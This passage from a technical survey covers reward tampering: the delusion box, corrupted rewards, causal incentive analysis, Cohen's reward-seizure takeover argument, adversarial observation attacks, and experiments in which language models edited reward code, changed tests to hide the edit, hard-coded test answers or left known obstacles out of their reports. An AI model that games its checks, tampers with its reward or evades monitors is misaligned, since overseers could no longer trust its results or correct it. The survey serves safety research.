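although its designers care only about the state $x$.

Suppose a heating agent earns 1 for every step at which the panel shows 20 degrees, minus a penalty for energy use. Heating the room carries a penalty of 0.3 per step, which leaves 0.7. A small heater beside the thermometer would hold the panel at 20 for a penalty of 0.01, so the agent could earn 0.99 per step while the room went cold. A thermostat can change its reading only by heating the room, but an agent with more actions available, and a reason to search through them, may find that heating the thermometer earns more.

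In the earlier cases, the attacker had to break into a system whose controller worked as the operator intended. Here the controller itself falsifies the signal, and it may have learned a better model of the plant than the operator has. Even without malice, the agent has a reason to tamper if doing so would raise its reward.

### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, asked which kinds of agent would falsify their own observations if they easily could. They put a "delusion box" between the agent and its environment. At each step the agent chooses an ordinary action and a program $d$ for the box. The environment then produces an observation $o^e$, and the agent receives $o = d(o^e)$. The agents are idealised planners that no real computer could run, so the differences between them come from their goals, not from limits on their ability.

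An agent that maximises reward programs the box to report the highest reward, 1, at every step. Let $P$ be the probability it assigns to the box being there, and $\bar r$ the average reward it expects without using it. Using the box is worth more than $P$ per step, while leaving it alone is worth at most $P\bar r + (1-P)$. The agent therefore switches to the box by the time

$$P > \frac{1}{2-\bar r}.$$

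For an agent whose honest reward $\bar r$ is 0.7, the threshold is 77 per cent. The threshold rises with $\bar r$ but stays below 100 per cent as long as $\bar r$ is below 1.

A second agent seeks a goal and judges from its observations whether it has reached it. The value it places on reaching the goal halves with each step of delay. If three false observations would satisfy the goal and the real work takes 12 steps, the agent uses the box once $P$ exceeds $2^{3-12}$, or about 0.2 per cent. An agent that seeks to predict its observations correctly also uses the box, because it can program the box to produce a sequence that is easy to predict. In control terms, it makes the residual zero by changing the measurement instead of improving the model.

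Only an agent that seeks knowledge avoids using the box constantly. It looks for observations that rule out as many candidate environments as possible, and it learns nothing from a signal it wrote itself. This helps a designer only a little, because such an agent would study the heated room but have no reason to keep it warm.

Ring and Orseau then let the environment rewrite the agent's program. In a simplified case, the reward-maximising agent behaves exactly like one whose only aim is to survive, because the delusion box guarantees full reward as long as the agent's program stays intact. The agent can also use the box to falsify only its reward, so that it still receives accurate information about threats. They support most of these results with arguments, not formal proofs.

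### When some rewards are false

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, study rewards that are accurate in some states and false in others, whether because of a bug, a bad sensor or the agent's own interference. They start from a Markov decision process, the standard model in which each action moves the agent from one state to another with known or learnable probabilities. Each state $s$ has a true reward $\dot R(s)$, and a corruption function $C_s$ turns this into the reward that the agent observes:

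$$\hat R(s) = C_s(\dot R(s)).$$

They measure failure by regret, the true reward that an agent loses compared with one that knows the whole problem.

Everitt and colleagues prove that if every true reward function and every corruption function is possible, any agent's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst possible agent. For each possible world, they construct a mirror world in which the true reward is $1-\dot R(s)$ instead of $\dot R(s)$, but the corruption makes the observed rewards the same. The agent therefore behaves identically in both worlds. Over $t$ steps, its true rewards in the two worlds add up to $t$, so a higher total in one means a lower total in the other. The proof about false sensors also relied on two explanations for the same readings.

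The way around this problem is to limit the corruption and give the agent richer feedback. In one of the paper's examples, a household robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor. Suppose there are four rooms, and in each the robot can ask about the reward for being in any of them. The shower is the only corrupt state, so every answer the robot receives there may be false.

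| Where the robot asks | Kitchen | Hall | Bedroom | Shower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen | **0.8** | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Hall | 0.8 | **0.5** | 0.6 | 0 |
| Bedroom | 0.8 | 0.5 | **0.6** | 0 |
| Shower | 0 | 0 | 0 | **1** |

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the robot observes only the reward of the room it is in, so it sees only the four figures in bold. The shower looks best, so the robot stays there and earns nothing of value. Telling it that at most one room is corrupt would not help, because any of the four figures could be the false one. If the robot could see the whole table, it could find the true rewards by taking the majority value in each column.

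Everitt and colleagues prove that an agent can learn the true rewards if at most $q$ states are corrupt and it can observe each state's reward either from a state known to be safe or from more than $2q$ states. This is the condition for correcting $q$ false sensors that all measure the same quantity. They call the arrangement decoupled because the agent can learn about a state from other states. Stories about human behaviour or careful human evaluations in a laboratory could provide such feedback. Watching a supervisor act may not be enough, because the agent would learn mainly about states within easy reach.

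The theorem assumes that corruption depends on where the robot asks, not on what it asks about. This assumption would fail if the people in every room wrongly praised the shower, because the whole last column would be false. Tampering can also break the limit on $q$. Suppose the robot can overwrite the program that stores these answers. A state must now record the room and whether the program is intact, which makes eight states. The four with an overwritten program are corrupt, and so is the shower with an intact one. With five corrupt states, majority voting would need more than ten observing states, but only eight exist. A laboratory could still serve as a safe state, but only if the designers restored the program before the robot used any answers there.

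Without richer feedback, randomness can limit the loss. A quantilising agent picks at random among the states whose observed reward is above a threshold, instead of going to the state with the highest observed reward. If a fraction $f$ of states may be corrupt and high rewards are common enough, its regret per step is at most $1-(1-\sqrt f)^2$. This bound is about 0.06 if one state in a thousand may be corrupt, and 0.75 if one in four may be.

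### Two routes to a higher reward

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, ask when tampering would be useful to an agent. They draw causal influence diagrams, in which arrows connect the agent's actions, the state of the world and the reward. An agent can have a reason to influence a variable only if that variable lies on a path of arrows from one of the agent's actions to its reward, but such a path does not guarantee that the agent has a reason.

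The agent's action is meant to affect the reward by changing the state of the world. In reward function tampering, the action affects the reward by changing the program that computes it. In input tampering, the action changes how the observation depends on the world, which changes the observation and therefore the reward. The heater beside the thermometer is an example of input tampering, while o3 tampered with the reward function when it replaced its scoring function.

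Neither term covers an agent that exploits a badly chosen reward without tampering with the reward process, and preventing tampering would not correct such a reward. The 2017 paper mentions a boat-racing program that circled in a lagoon, hitting the same targets, and lost every race.

The researchers compare their remedies on a grid where an agent pushes rocks and diamonds towards a goal area. The user wants diamonds, but the initial reward function rewards rocks. The agent can correct the function by visiting the user, or change it by stepping on certain squares. A standard agent changes the function to reward both rocks and diamonds, then collects them all.

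One remedy is for the agent to judge all future outcomes by its present reward function, so that it gains nothing from having a more generous function later. If the agent also considers how a changed function would alter its own later behaviour, it has a reason to keep the present one. In the grid, this agent avoids the user and keeps collecting rocks. If the agent plans as though its present function will guide all its later actions, it has no reason to change the function or prevent a correction, and it ends up collecting diamonds.

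An agent can also treat the intended reward function as unknown and the user's instructions as evidence about it. Such an agent visits the user as soon as possible. In a variation, the agent infers which reward function the user would have chosen if the agent had followed some fixed, safe policy, such as going straight to the user and staying there. The agent then gains nothing by manipulating the actual user.

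Input tampering calls for other remedies. In a second grid, the agent can in effect tape pictures of diamonds to its camera. A reward function based on the whole history of actions and observations can withhold reward once the agent has done this. Alternatively, the reward can depend on what the agent believes about the world instead of what the camera shows. In the cold room, suppose the agent uses the small heater to raise the thermometer's reading from 12 degrees to 20. If the agent's model includes that heater, the agent subtracts the eight degrees and still estimates 12, so a reward based on its estimate stays low. The operator's estimator lacks this information about the agent's action and would need to detect the false part of the reading.

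| Remedy | Main assumptions | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Present reward function, taking later changes into account | The function affects the world only through the agent's actions, pays only for states of the world, and gives no clue to what will happen next | The agent has a reason to resist correction |
| Present reward function, ignoring later changes | The function affects the world only through the agent's actions and pays only for states of the world | The agent neither protects the function from accidents nor prepares for updates |
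| Learning the intended function from the user | The designer has correctly described how instructions relate to the user's aims | Heavy computation; the agent may reject valid corrections or press the user for information |
| The function the user would have chosen under a safe policy | The agent can learn how the user responds, and the user responds in the same way in both cases | Heavy computation; the agent may ignore a correction that the safe policy would not have prompted |
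| Reward for the whole history | Some fixed policy reliably performs the task | A function that checks for one known solution is no easier to write than the solution |
| Reward for the agent's beliefs | The reward function can interpret the beliefs, and observations sometimes reveal progress | Retraining the agent's model may change how it represents beliefs, and so what the reward pays for |

These assumptions can fail in practice. For example, if other agents can inspect an agent's reward function, the agent may benefit from changing it to convince them that it will cooperate.

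Bill Hibbard, who proposed rewarding beliefs, accepts that this requires an accurate model of the environment. In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, he replies that an agent with a bad model has simpler problems than tampering, since it might mistake a pistol for a hair dryer. That is a fair point about large errors, but a model can be accurate enough to run a heater and still be wrong about how an unfamiliar action affects the camera.

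### The argument that advanced agents seize their reward

In 2022, Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne argued in *AI Magazine* that a sufficiently advanced agent would probably take control of its reward, with fatal consequences for humanity. *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, a summary for general readers in The Conversation, uses the example of a magic box that displays how good the world is as a number between 0 and 1. A camera reads the number and passes it to the agent as its reward. The agent's experience so far fits two hypotheses. Either the reward is the number on the box, or it is the number the camera sees.

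Cohen defends the argument's six assumptions in a later essay, *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*. The first is that an advanced agent can form hypotheses about its environment at least as well as a person can, so it will think of both hypotheses. The second is that it understands the costs and benefits of learning and acts on them, so it will test the hypotheses if a test is worth the trouble.

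The third assumption is that the agent has no strong built-in bias against the camera hypothesis. Cohen concedes that an agent that has only seen chessboards probably would have one, because "reward comes from winning at chess" is a much simpler hypothesis than one that describes a computer somewhere on Earth simulating chess. He expects agents that do economically useful work to need a model of the real world, which would remove most of this difference in simplicity.

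The fourth is that the agent can run the test without giving up much. It could put a piece of paper with a different number between the box and the camera. Its reward would match the number on the paper, which would refute the box hypothesis, and from then on the agent would try to maximise what the camera sees. This is active probing again, used here by the agent to find out which signal controls its reward.

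The last two assumptions are that an agent with enough possible actions can probably achieve anything that no conceivable theoretical argument rules out, and that an advanced agent can probably beat a less capable opponent in any winnable contest. The agent can always make the camera slightly more likely to keep seeing a 1 by using more energy to protect it from accidents and people. It would therefore compete with humans for all available energy and win.

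The fifth assumption is the weakest part of the argument, because failing to find a proof that something is impossible is poor evidence that a particular agent can do it. But an agent could cover the lens without being able to defeat humanity, so someone who rejects the last two assumptions may still have to accept that the agent will tamper.

The fourth assumption depends on how far ahead the agent plans. Suppose the heating agent needs ten steps to set up the small heater and earns no reward during them. Over $N$ steps, tampering earns $0.99(N-10)$ and honest heating earns $0.7N$, so tampering earns more only if the agent plans at least 35 steps ahead. Cohen accepts that a short planning horizon makes this assumption seriously doubtful, and that agents which stop learning cannot run the experiment. But he expects many developers to want agents that plan over long periods and continue to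 learn. Using estimates that he describes as deliberately optimistic, he calculates a chance of at least 39 per cent that advanced AI will cause an existential catastrophe. The reliability of this figure depends on those estimates, which are personal judgements.

Cohen also criticises the remedies in the causal analysis. He considers reward function tampering a "phantom" problem for agents that plan with a model, because an agent that is given its reward function need not model it as something its actions could change. He thinks the real danger is input tampering, and that basing reward on the agent's beliefs would work only if someone could write a perfect model of the world by hand. Everitt and colleagues let the agent learn its model, but they require the reward function to interpret that model correctly. For a model of the real world, that might be about as hard as writing the model by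 hand.

### Must a trained system aim at reward?

Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, objects to treating trained systems as if they sought reward. He calls an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably chooses reward without completing the task over completing the task without reward. Training with rewards need not produce such an agent. In a 2023 note, he limits the essay to model-free policy gradient methods, which adjust an agent's behaviour directly instead of having it plan with a model of the world. The simplest of these changes the agent's parameters $\theta$ after each action by

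$$\Delta\theta = \eta\, r\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(\text{action} \mid \text{observation}),$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the probability of choosing that action and $\eta$ sets the size of the change. A larger reward makes the action more likely in future, but the reward does not have to appear in anything the trained agent represents or pursues. If the heating agent never happens to switch on the small heater, no update makes it more likely to do so, however much reward it would have earned. Ring and Orseau's agent needs no such accident, because it can calculate the benefit beforehand.

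Cohen replies that some tasks cannot be done well without pursuing reward deliberately. He imagines an agent that plays a series of unfamiliar video games, 50 times each. To succeed, it has to work out from its early attempts at each game what produces reward, and then do that. He argues that an agent that had learned this strategy would consider using it elsewhere. People learn partly from reward signals in the brain but mostly do not try to maximise them. Cohen thinks this shows little about reinforcement learning, because many human desires are innate.

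The video games show that a capable agent needs to be able to investigate a score, but not that it would prefer a false score to a completed task, which is Turner's test. An agent could learn to look for whatever counts as winning in a new game and still have no interest in the memory cell that stores the result.

Another reply is that training can select for tampering whatever the agent's motives. If an agent stumbles on the small heater during training, it receives a reward of 0.99 instead of 0.7, and the update reinforces whatever led it there, even if the agent has no concept of reward. Turner's objection therefore gets weaker as tampering gets easier to discover by accident, and is weakest when a few ordinary actions are enough. It is also less reassuring about agents that plan with a model and evaluate each plan by its predicted reward, because those agents are designed to aim at reward.

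### Which results from control theory carry over?

The results about what a monitor cannot detect also apply when a learning agent tampers with the data, because they depend only on the data the monitor receives and not on who falsified it. The protection methods mostly rely on something the attacker cannot reach or predict, but a learning agent may be able to reach or predict it.

| Result | What it relies on | When the controller is the one tampering |
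|---|---|---|
| No monitor can detect readings that match an honest run | Only the data available to the monitor | Holds |
| Voting masks a faulty sensor | Sensors that fail independently | Fails for all the sensors within the agent's reach, which then share a common cause |
| An estimator can correct $q$ false sensors | A known limit on $q$ | Holds only while the agent cannot extend its reach beyond $q$ |
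| A stealthy sensor attack does limited harm to a stable plant | A correct model and the true commands | Holds only if the operator runs the estimator and records the commands independently |
| A secret watermark exposes a false sensor | Honest actuators, a known plant and a secret | Fails if the agent generates the watermark; can hold if the operator does |
| A biased source still gives some information | A small, known bias | Fails if the agent wants the highest reward in every state |

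With an outside attacker, the limit $q$ describes the attacker's access, such as how many meters he could break into. With a learning agent, $q$ also depends on what the agent discovers. An agent that learns to overwrite one of three reward programs on the same computer can probably overwrite them all, so the engineer would have to count them as one group, like the A320's three vanes, rather than as three channels. The estimate of $q$ may also become too low as the agent gets more capable, even if the hardware doesn't change.

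For secret probing to work, the operator would have to add small random amounts of heat after the agent has issued its command, and test whether the reported temperatures respond. Satchidanandan and Kumar's theorem could then apply, but the operator would also need a record of the agent's commands that the agent can't alter. Otherwise, the agent could carry out a covert attack, which this probing does not expose. Even with such a record, the theorem covers only the temperature reading, so it doesn't help if the agent overwrites the program that turns the reading into a reward.

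The theorem also requires an equation that predicts how the plant will respond. Engineers have one for a room or a water tank, but nobody has one for whether software is well written or a patient has received good advice. Designers turn to learned rewards for tasks like these. A random check on such work can still be useful, but the theorem's limit on how much distortion can go unnoticed doesn't apply.

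Control theorists have to take an attacker's aims as given, but the designer of a learning agent has some influence over what the agent is trying to achieve. Everitt and colleagues therefore use causal analysis to look for ways to remove the agent's reason for tampering instead of blocking its access. They doubt that isolating or encrypting the reward process will keep working as agents become more capable. They suggest combining rewards for beliefs with an agent that ignores future changes to its reward function. Under their assumptions, this agent has no reason to tamper with either its reward function or its observations. They left it to later work to turn these principles into practical algorithms and test them where tampering is possible.

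## What have experiments on AI systems found about falsified and tampered signals?

Researchers have fed learning systems false observations and have also given them chances to falsify signals themselves. The early attacks with false observations used video games. A program that plays from the screen has the image as its only sensor input, and its score immediately shows how much a false image harms its play.

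### Small changes to the screen

Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, attacked programs that had learned to play four Atari games. Each program was a neural network that turned recent screen images into a choice of action. Researchers call such a rule a policy. The attacker added to each image $x$ the change

$$\eta = \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J),$$

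where $J$ measures how far the network is from choosing its preferred action. Every pixel shifts by the same small amount $\varepsilon$, in whichever direction weakens that preference most. With brightness running from 0 to 1, a shift of 0.001 often cut the score by half or more. The steps in an ordinary 8-bit image are about four times as large, so an attacker could make this change only inside the computer, after the camera had produced its numbers. Other attacks changed a few pixels by large amounts. One drew a false ball in Pong below the real one.

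Qu, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Minimalistic Attacks*, found that altering 0.01 per cent of the input in Breakout was enough to degrade all four policies they tested. For one of the four, altering 1 per cent of the frames was enough.

### Training for the worst reading

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, put such attacks into a Markov decision process. When the true state is $s$, an adversary shows the agent a false state $\hat s$ from a set $B(s)$ of states close to $s$. The agent acts on $\hat s$, but the environment pays the reward and moves on according to $s$. For a fixed policy $\pi$, the value of each state under the worst adversary satisfies

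$$V(s) = \min_{\hat s \in B(s)} \sum_a \pi(a \mid \hat s) \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\,\big[R(s,a,s') + \gamma V(s')\big],$$

where $p$ gives the probability of the next state $s'$, $R$ is the reward and $\gamma$ discounts later rewards. Repeating this calculation converges to the answer, so a designer can work out how badly a given policy might do.

Finding the best policy is harder. An ordinary Markov decision process always has an optimal policy that is deterministic. With the adversary, a random policy can beat every deterministic one, and sometimes no policy is best in every state. In a three-state example from Zhang and colleagues, the adversary makes states look like one another, and the policy that would normally be optimal earns no reward. A policy that ignores its observations and acts at random still earns some reward, as the regulator did in Ashby's game when the disturber wrote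 the report.

Zhang and colleagues also bound the loss that the adversary can cause:

$$\text{loss} \le \alpha \max_{s,\;\hat s \in B(s)} D_{TV}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s),\, \pi(\cdot \mid \hat s)\big), \qquad \alpha = 2\left[1 + \frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\right]\max|R|.$$

The total variation distance $D_{TV}$ is the largest change the false state can make to the probability of any set of actions. The bound is very loose. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and rewards between 0 and 1, $\alpha$ is about 19,800, although the total discounted reward cannot exceed 100. The bound is therefore informative only if false states change the probabilities by less than about half a percentage point. It still suggests training a policy to act similarly in similar states.

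In the heated room, a false reading half a degree too low can switch a heater from off to full power if it turns fully on below 20 degrees. If the power instead falls gradually from full at 15 degrees to zero at 25, the same false reading changes it by only 5 per cent of full power. Like any reduction in loop gain, this also weakens the heater's correction of a cold spell.

Zhang and colleagues added a penalty for abrupt changes in action and tested the method on simulated robots learning to move. The attacker could change each normalised reading by at most the amount shown. The scores are average rewards over 50 episodes.

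| Robot | Largest change | Ordinary policy, no attack | Ordinary policy, random errors | Ordinary policy, worst attack tried | Penalised policy, no attack | Penalised policy, worst attack tried |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.075 | 3,168 | 2,915 | 734 | 3,523 | 1,403 |
| Walker | 0.05 | 4,620 | 4,480 | 914 | 4,912 | 2,468 |
| Humanoid | 0.075 | 5,271 | 5,648 | 884 | 6,624 | 6,074 |

Random errors reduced the ordinary hopper's reward by 8 per cent, while deliberately chosen errors of the same maximum size reduced it by 77 per cent. A test with random noise would therefore be almost useless for predicting the effect of an attack. The penalty did not make these robots perform worse when nobody was attacking, though it might have done so for a controller with less freedom.

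Attacking the policy during training, the more obvious remedy, failed badly. A hopper trained with attacks on half the steps scored only 174, even without attacks afterwards.

A robustness score also depends on which attacks the researchers tried. A second penalised hopper, trained with a different approximation, kept 3,698 of its 3,704 points under an older attack but only 1,224 under a stronger attack that Zhang and colleagues designed.

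Their theory assumes that the false state depends only on the present true state, so it does not cover an attacker who uses memory to build up an error over time. *TCRL* (2026) trains policies against false states that are linked from one step to the next. In its experiments, the policies withstood the worst attacks of this kind and stayed safe under attacks without such links.

*Admissable* (2026) studies missing readings rather than false ones. It compares policies trained with randomly missing readings to policies trained with the most harmful gaps. The second method gave better worst-case performance for a hopper, a walker and a four-legged "ant", and its advantage grew with the number of readings. The ant trained with random gaps seemed robust but failed catastrophically when certain readings went missing.

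### A reward made of blocks

In most simulations, an agent cannot tamper with its reward because the reward reaches it through a channel outside the simulated world. *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) removed that channel by storing the reward as the distance between two blocks in a simulated three-dimensional room. The agent could push, lift or throw the blocks like any other object. Moving one block falsified the next reward, and moving the other falsified every reward from then on. The simulator kept a separate record of the true reward, so the researchers always knew when the agent's reward was false.

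In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (2020), Uesato, Kumar and colleagues trained agents in this world to collect apples. A small apple was worth 1 point, and a large one behind a locked door was worth 10. They counted an episode as tampering if the stored reward ever differed from the true one by more than 10.

| What the agent learned from | Episodes with tampering | Average true reward |
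|---|---|---|
| Reward stored in the blocks | 78% | 1.0 |
| Secure reward (the control) | 6% | 14.8 |
| Approval of the action it took, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Approval of a separately drawn action, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval of the action it took, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Approval of a separately drawn action, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |

The control agent, whose reward was secure, gained nothing by moving the blocks but still disturbed them in 6 per cent of episodes, presumably by accident, so 6 per cent is the base rate. The standard agent's figure of 78 per cent is imprecise, since its results varied by 20 percentage points across three training runs.

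In the last four rows, a supervisor scores how good each action is, including its later consequences, and the agent maximises that score one step at a time. This setup alone removed much of the tampering. The agent no longer went looking for the blocks, but it still used them when its route to the apples passed near them.

Drawing a separate action to ask about removes this remaining incentive. At each step the agent draws two actions from the same policy, carries out one and asks the supervisor to score the other. Suppose the heating agent can either heat the room, which the supervisor scores 1, or heat the thermometer, which the supervisor scores 0 but which adds 10 to whatever score the agent receives. An agent that learns from the action it took gets 10 for heating the thermometer and 1 for heating the room. If it instead draws both actions independently, choosing each option half the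 time, it receives the false 10 on half the steps, whichever action it asked about. Heating the room then scores 6 on average and heating the thermometer scores 5, which is the same one-point difference as in the supervisor's own scores.

The proof holds only if tampering adds the same amount to every answer. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that many realistic kinds of tampering do not, and an agent that could overwrite only the answers about the thermometer would still gain from tampering. The supervisor must also judge long-term consequences well. In the experiment, the supervisor's scores came from a network that had already learned the task with a secure reward, and designers of a new system would not have such a network.

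### From flattery to the reward file

In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Carson Denison and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic tested whether a language model that learns easy forms of cheating goes on to tamper with its reward. They trained a model on a series of tasks, from flattering users about politics to altering a checklist so that unfinished work looked complete. They then gave it a new task in which it could edit the code that computed its reward. It edited this code in 45 of 32,768 trials, and in seven of those it also changed the tests that might have revealed the edit. A model without this training never tampered in 100,000 trials.

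The model tampered in about one in 700 trials, in a setting the researchers had built to allow it. But comparison with the control shows that the training led to the tampering. Training the model to stop the earlier cheating made tampering rarer but did not eliminate it.

### Is it tampering, or a weak test?

A coding agent's test results measure whether its program works. The agent can falsify the result by editing the test, or it can leave the test alone and write a program that recognises the test's inputs and returns the expected answers. In terms of the landlord's temperature log, editing the test changes the reading, while the special-purpose program changes the relation between the reading and the goal. Protecting the test files would stop only the editing. Many published cheating rates count both methods together.

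Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, mostly measured how agents responded to a faulty test. Each programming problem included one test that expected a wrong answer, so every correct program failed it. The instructions prohibited agents from altering or bypassing tests and allowed them to stop and explain the problem. An agent that passed the faulty test had therefore almost certainly broken the rules, so Vaid did not need to guess its intentions. Vaid included edits to the test file in the count of these passes but did not list them separately.

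About 16,000 of the study's 20,111 agents ran on one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. Among these, 7 per cent of those working alone cheated. In teams that shared a record of earlier work, 94 per cent of those that saw a teammate's accepted cheat also cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases with an accepted cheat in view.

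Small changes in wording had large effects. When single agents read a sentence saying that work which passed the visible tests would be accepted, 30 of 68 cheated with no example to copy. Without that sentence, 4 of 68 team agents with an empty record cheated. *Quickly Assessing Reward Hacking-like Behavior in LLMs*, which used four scenarios in 2025, also found that rates depended heavily on the prompt, so a cheating rate describes a model in a particular setting.

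Cheating spread even when it was caught. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them in the record also cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44 per cent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, against 2 per cent of the others. On a second problem, every agent in these networks followed the rule. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so the results are better evidence of how cheating spreads than of how often it starts. They also show a common-mode failure, so an engineer who used such agents to check one another's measurements could not treat them as independent sensors.

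Gray Swan (2026), a company that tests AI systems, launched a public Frontier Hazard Tracker in December. The tracker's cheating benchmark covers any exploitation of weak objectives or evaluation criteria, so it does not measure tampering separately. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 per cent of runs across 25 scenarios and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1 per cent, according to TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* lists the highest rates, 50.9 per cent for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

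Even the lowest rate matters for an agent that works all day. If an agent had an independent 0.8 per cent chance of cheating at each opportunity, it would have a 55 per cent chance of cheating at least once in 100 opportunities.

Britain's AI Security Institute found that every model it examined sometimes tried to cheat in its cybersecurity tests, in which a model must find a hidden string of characters. The institute's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes models searching the internet for solutions, attacking machines outside the target and probing the evaluation software for the answer. A model that cheats in these ways can still submit the correct string, so the measurement is accurate but no longer indicates skill. NIST, the US standards institute, describes a related problem called "solution contamination", in which an agent uses information it would not have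 in the situation the test imitates.

In METR's tests, o3 tampered directly with measurement by replacing a scoring function. METR adds that such models can say users don't want this behaviour and disavow it when asked. Models can also distort a measurement they supply themselves, the report on their own work. OpenAI found that its GPT-6.2 models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out obstacles they knew about, according to a passage thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

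Some benchmarks now distinguish tampering with the evaluation from cheating that leaves it intact. *RewardHackingAgents* (Atinafu and Cohen, 2026) records tampering with the evaluator as a separate category. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) checks for both edited test files and hard-coded answers. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tests 13 models on longer tasks whose shortcuts range from skipping a verification step to altering the functions that evaluate the work.

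| Work | Where the opportunity came from | Did the agent alter the measurement? |
|---|---|---|
| Uesato and colleagues | Built into the simulated world | Yes |
| METR | Flaws in the tasks and scoring code | In some runs |
| Vaid | A deliberately wrong test | Seldom; edits are part of the total |
| Gray Swan | Built into 25 scenarios | The total does not separate this |
| AISI | Gaps in security tests, including one set up wrongly by mistake | Mostly no |
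| Gabor and colleagues | Built into a coding environment | In some cases, with a separate check for edits |

When researchers build an opportunity to cheat into a test, they can easily count instances of cheating and compare models, but they cannot tell from the test how often an agent would find such an opportunity in ordinary work.

### The diamond in the vault

In 2021 the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit organisation, published a report on what it called eliciting latent knowledge. The report describes a hypothetical AI that operates a vault to protect a diamond. The AI predicts what the vault's cameras will show after each possible plan, and the owners pick a plan whose predicted images show the diamond in place. Some plans would let a thief take the diamond and leave a picture of it in front of the camera. To predict the image correctly, the AI may have to represent both the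 picture and the theft. The owners want the AI to report the theft, even though the images look perfect.

The owners could train the AI to answer "Is the diamond still there?" on cases where they know the answer. But two rules would fit those cases. One reports what the AI has worked out about the diamond, and the other predicts what a person watching the cameras would believe. The rules give the same answer whenever the cameras are right, and the owners can label only cases they understand.

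In the undetectable attacks on linear plants, a monitor has only the readings and commands, but the vault's owners can also examine the network's internal activity. If that activity reflects the theft, it could reveal the theft even when the readings look normal, but somebody still has to find the relevant part of the activity.

### Four datasets with false positives

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) presents a test of this problem with known answers. Each example has a text, several yes-or-no measurements, and a correct answer hidden from the detector. The trusted examples are simple, and their measurements always match the correct answer. In the untrusted examples, every measurement may be yes even though the correct answer is no. The detector can train only on the texts and measurements from both sets.

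One dataset consists of short computer programs in which a robber and a protector act on a vault. Afterwards, three checks test for a diamond's hardness, shine and name. A program can remove the diamond and still pass all three checks. The table shows how often this kind of deception occurred in each training set, and how well a network could predict whether all the measurements would be positive, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

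| Dataset | Hidden truth | False share of untrusted examples with every measurement positive | Predicting the measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | Is the diamond still there? | 1 in 5 | 0.93 |
| Generated stories | Will an AI character's plan meet its profit target? | Nearly half | 0.91 |
| Text properties | Does a text meet the last condition on a list? | About 1 in 11 | 0.75 |
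| Function correctness | Is a program correct? | 1 in 9 | 0.80 |

The simplest detector is trained on the trusted examples and works only if the rule it learns also holds for the others. Another is trained to predict the measurements on all the examples, because it may be less confident about the false ones. Most other methods train a probe, a simple classifier, on the second network's internal activity.

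The most successful probe overall learned to recognise examples in which the measurements disagreed, which can be a sign of tampering that only partly worked. It was then applied to examples where all the measurements agreed, to detect the same sign. A second probe flagged examples that seemed unlike the trusted ones. A third method removed the direction in the network's internal activity that showed whether all the measurements were positive, then trained a probe on what remained. The last method, exclusion fine-tuning, retrained the network while withholding the overall result for some untrusted examples.

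Roger and colleagues scored each detector by the probability that it would rate a random genuine success above a random false one. They also trained a network on the ground truth to serve as a ceiling. On the diamond programs, four methods beat the simple detectors, but the paper is inconsistent about how close they came to the ceiling. All four are well short of it in the discussion but close to it in the summary table. On the stories, the disagreement probe did best but was still far from the ceiling, and some detectors trained on trusted examples did worse than chance. The disagreement probe also did best on text properties. On function correctness, no method significantly narrowed the gap between the simple detectors and the ceiling, probably because the networks could barely predict the test results.

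These scores do not translate directly into a usable alarm. If a detector's ratings for false and genuine successes followed bell curves of equal width, a detector scoring 0.9 would catch about 57 per cent of the false successes while wrongly flagging 5 per cent of the genuine ones.

The ground-truth labels were also more reliable in some datasets than in others. Running a vault program shows whether the diamond is there. In the stories, however, the language model GPT-4 generated both the auditor's findings and the "truth" about the profit, so a detector that matched the labels perfectly would have matched GPT-4's output. No AI learned to tamper in any of the four datasets, because the researchers wrote the deceptive actions or had GPT-4 generate them.

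### Tampering that adapts to the detector

In the diamond dataset, the training and test programs used actions from the same set. The detectors had no labels for the deceptive programs, but they had trained on programs of the same kind. Success on this dataset therefore does not show that a detector would recognise a new form of tampering.

Detectors for coding agents can read everything the agent did. Gabor and colleagues found that a language model was very effective at judging unambiguous cases and that extra hidden tests added little. AISI used a language model as a monitor and revised it several times to reduce false alarms. It then tested the monitor on examples of cheating that people had already identified, to estimate how much the monitor missed. AISI treats its measured rates of cheating as lower limits because the monitor may still miss some cases.

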